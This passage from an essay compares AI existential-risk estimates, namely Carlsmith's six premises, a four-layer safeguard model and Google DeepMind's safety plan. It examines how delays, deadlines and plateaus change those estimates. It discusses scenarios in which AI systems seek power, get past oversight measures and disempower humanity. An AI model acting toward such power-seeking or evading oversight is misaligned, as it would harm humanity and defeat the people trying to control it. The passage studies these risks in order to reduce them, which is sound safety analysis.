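With four safeguards, the difference is much larger, because the probability that all four fail is about 33% rather than 6.25%. The 33% is also the average of the strong optimist's and the pessimist's results, so someone who thinks those two views are equally likely to be right should put the chance of doom at 33%. If they instead averaged the two views' failure probabilities for each safeguard, they would wrongly arrive at the moderate optimist's 6.25%, about a fifth of the correct figure.

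Cappelen and colleagues claim that the challenges facing each layer are structurally independent of those facing the others. But they concede that strategic conflict between people and AI would threaten both alignment and oversight. Political conditions also affect several layers. If there has been no cultural plateau, governments have probably failed to cooperate, and they may also cooperate badly on oversight. Anyone who estimates f₄ should therefore imagine a world in which much has already gone wrong.

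Safeguards can also compensate for one another. Accidents that show alignment is difficult might make governments more willing to ban powerful AI. If one safeguard works 90% of the time in one kind of world and 10% of the time in another, and a second safeguard does the reverse, they both fail together only 9% of the time in either.

Suppose the three business-as-usual assumptions, about investment, incentives and the absence of barriers to capability, each have a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one assumption fails is about 49%. If the assumptions can only fail together, it is 20%. The failures are probably connected, because disappointing training runs can drive investors away, so it would be a mistake to count them as three separate reasons to expect safety.

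### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith estimated the probability that each of his premises would be true by 2070 if the earlier ones were true. The last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful planning systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
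| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Halving the probability of the first premise, to 32.5%, lowers the estimated total risk from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving the probability of strong incentives would have the same effect. Either would be a dramatic change in the prospects for building AI, and would lower the estimated risk by about 2.5 percentage points.

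Being certain that people will build such systems wouldn't raise the total very much either. If the first two premises were both certain, the other four would give just under 10%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changing the first two probabilities alone couldn't produce that figure, so if he still used the same six steps, he must have raised at least one of the later probabilities too.

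The business-as-usual assumptions change the risk estimate by more percentage points for people who think powerful AI is very dangerous. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 52% for the first two premises together, but expects a catastrophe in 90% of the cases where both hold, would put the total risk at 47%. Halving the chance that the systems get built would lower that estimate by 23 points.

These calculations assume that the probabilities of the later premises stay the same. A long slump might give researchers more time to learn how to build safe systems. If that lowered the probability of the third premise from 40% to 30%, the total would be 1.9% instead of 2.6%. But the few developers left after a slump might be less careful. If the probability of the fourth premise rose from 65% to 80% and the third stayed at 40%, the total would be 3.2%.

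Carlsmith calls his estimate highly unstable and warns that he assigns subjective probabilities to imprecise claims. Multiplying a long chain of probabilities also magnifies any consistent bias. If each of his six probabilities were nine-tenths of its correct value, the total would be about half the correct figure.

Dung thinks that arguments such as Carlsmith's tend to underestimate the risk for another reason. They leave out some routes to catastrophe, such as people's deliberate misuse of AI. He therefore treats their results as lower bounds and suggests combining them with the upper bounds from the four-layer model. If a person's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates is wrong.

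For example, nobody can consistently accept both a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and the moderate optimist's 6.25% risk over thousands of years, if both figures refer to the same kind of catastrophe. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check, but agreement between the two methods wouldn't prove much, since the same person may have brought the same biases to both.

### Why the deadline matters

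Carlsmith estimates the risk by 2070, a date he chose partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Dung's argument for human disempowerment runs to 2100, and Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead. The same delay can therefore affect their estimates very differently.

Suppose that dangerously capable AI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2090. These dates are invented, but they give a 67% chance of arrival by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 65% estimate for feasibility. Now suppose that a slowdown delays every possible arrival date by 20 years.

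| Deadline | Chance of arrival without the delay | Chance with a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 67% | 33% |
| 2100 | 100% | 83% |
| 4000 | 100% | 100% |

If the chance of catastrophe once the AI exists stays the same, the delay halves the risk of catastrophe before 2070, reduces the risk before 2100 by a sixth, and leaves the risk before 4000 unchanged. Two people who agree about all the effects of a funding crash could therefore still disagree about whether it greatly reduces "the risk from AI", if they have different dates in mind.

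A delay can also be unimportant if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive well before the deadline. If it would otherwise arrive between 2030 and 2040, a 20-year delay moves it to between 2050 and 2060, which is still before 2070. The sooner powerful AI is forecast to arrive, the less a delay of a given length reduces even Carlsmith's estimate.

A longer period also gives small risks more time to accumulate. If powerful AI had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the total risk would be about 4% by 2070, 7% by 2100 and 63% after a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that oversight is unlikely to keep working for thousands of years. Most safety techniques depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and surviving that long would require near-perfect safety.

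The yearly risk might fall as people got better at controlling AI. If it started at 0.1% and halved every 50 years, the cumulative risk would never exceed about 7%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would fall so steadily. They expect new abilities to appear occasionally before anyone has made them safe, and they expect developers to use any improvement in safety to build more powerful systems. This reasonably describes developers under commercial pressure today, but nobody can know whether it will describe people a thousand years from now.

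Plateaus are also less likely to last over the long horizon. A ban that has a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 64% chance of lasting until 2070, but almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Anyone using the four-layer model should therefore choose a deadline before estimating its probabilities.

### Dangers that need no further progress

If AI stopped improving tomorrow, people could still misuse existing systems. In 2025 Shah and colleagues noted that AI had found at least one previously unknown security flaw in real software, and by the summer of 2026 AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. A plateau would leave these abilities in place, and nobody could recall the open-weight models people had already downloaded.

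But a plateau would also help defenders. Shah and colleagues want to use AI to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and that would be easier if attackers' tools had stopped improving. Most cyberattacks would fall far short of a catastrophe. Existing AI would be more dangerous if it gave a small group the knowledge it lacked to build a weapon that could kill millions.

Cappelen and colleagues avoid part of this problem through their definition of a technical plateau, which excludes any plateau that leaves terrorists able to destroy humanity with AI. They add that if AI only slightly strengthened an already powerful terrorist group, one might attribute the disaster to the terrorists rather than to AI. Attributing it to the terrorists lowers the estimated risk from AI but doesn't make the disaster less likely.

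AI systems could also do harm by mistake. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. They think such mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary engineering practices like testing and gradual deployment work well against them. A plateau would give engineers more time to learn how a system fails.

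Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau doesn't protect humanity from accumulating harms, because the danger comes from how widely and closely AI systems are connected, not from the ability of any one system. Banks, armies and governments could keep adopting AI for decades after it stopped improving.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction in this way, even over hundreds of years, would be too powerful to count as a technical plateau. This reply keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau less likely. If widespread use of today's AI could eventually cause a collapse, progress has already gone too far for a barrier to help. Someone who accepts the reply should therefore lower their estimate for the first layer.

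Vredenburgh also objects that the model ignores a future in which people survive but live very badly, for example because AI systems take most of the resources. Cappelen and colleagues agree that their definition leaves this out, but think it is unlikely. They ask why AI systems that competed with people for resources would stop when people had barely enough to live on. The systems might stop because people were still useful to them, or because removing the last people would take more effort than it was worth.

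Gradual disempowerment is a related danger, in which people lose influence by handing over one task after another to AI, without any system seizing power. Shah and colleagues classify it as a structural risk, which nobody could prevent just by correcting one person's behaviour or one AI system. They leave it out of their safety plan because it needs its own solution. Gradual disempowerment might not require further progress in AI, since adoption lags behind capability. But present systems may need too much human help to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence. If so, a plateau at the present level would limit how far the process could go.

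Dangers that don't depend on further progress make the total risk less sensitive to the business-as-usual assumptions. Let B again be the event that someone builds dangerously capable AI, and let r be the risk of an AI catastrophe if nobody does. The total is then

P(B) × P(C | B) + (1 − P(B)) × r.

With Carlsmith's figures, P(B) is roughly 52% and P(C | B) is just under 10%. If r is 1%, an invented figure, the total risk is 5.6%. Halving P(B) lowers it to 3.3%, a reduction of about 41% rather than 50%. If r were as high as P(C | B), halving P(B) would not change the total risk, but existing systems would then have to be as dangerous as the ones in Carlsmith's argument.

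### What a failed assumption means for safety work

Shah and colleagues explain how Google DeepMind's safety plan would fare if progress stalled before AI became capable of severe harm. Much of their research would become less relevant, but the plan would "fail relatively gracefully" because there would also be less need for it. The company would have spent money on protection against systems that were never built.

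They are more worried that a new way of building AI could replace the present one. Many of their plans would then be unsuitable, and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. Their examples are computer emulations of human minds and systems that make little use of learning. Techniques for training language models to behave well might not work on either. Computer security measures, such as restricting what a system can access, would probably transfer better because they depend less on how the system works.

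A stall could also lead to a change of paradigm. If scaling stopped producing gains, companies would have more reason to look for a cheaper or better method, and researchers who had lost their jobs might have more time to try one. The danger could then return in a form that safety researchers hadn't prepared for. A stall would therefore justify spending less of the safety budget on tools that work only with present models, but not abandoning safety research altogether.

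A delay would make slower research more worthwhile. Shah and colleagues concentrate on measures that developers could quickly add to current systems, in case powerful AI arrives soon. They leave out more basic research that might take many years but offer greater safety. If a funding crash gave researchers another ten years, some of that work could be ready in time. But many safety researchers work for frontier developers and might lose their jobs in the crash. The delay would be of little use unless governments or charities paid for the research.

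The no-human-ceiling assumption affects how much help people need to oversee AI. Shah and colleagues expect people to need help from AI, which they call amplified oversight, to judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. If AI stopped at the human level, expert supervisors could check much more of its work unaided. They would still need help with the volume, because millions of copies could produce far more than people could read.

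The plan to prevent misuse also assumes that dangerous abilities will first appear in models from a few large developers, which can restrict access to them. This assumption could fail if someone found a way to produce the same abilities by combining several simple components. An attacker could then rebuild any component that a developer had protected. Controlling access to a few models would no longer be enough, so governments would need to put more effort into protecting possible targets.

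Successful safety work might make a ban less likely, which is a problem for people who rely on one. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety measure stops it, nobody is alarmed, and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further development in time.

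Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing to turn an accident or near-accident into support for a ban. They don't conclude that anyone should cause accidents or that researchers should stop preventing them. More controversially, they suggest that people who take this approach may have reason to prefer laws that hold developers liable after an accident to laws that require a licence before release, because licensing would prevent more accidents.

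Allowing an accident in the hope that it leads to a ban would be a dangerous bet. Preventing the accident saves lives with some certainty, while allowing it might not lead to a ban. A better way to pursue the same aim would be to make developers report every serious failure that their safeguards catch. Governments could then learn from a prevented attack on a city.
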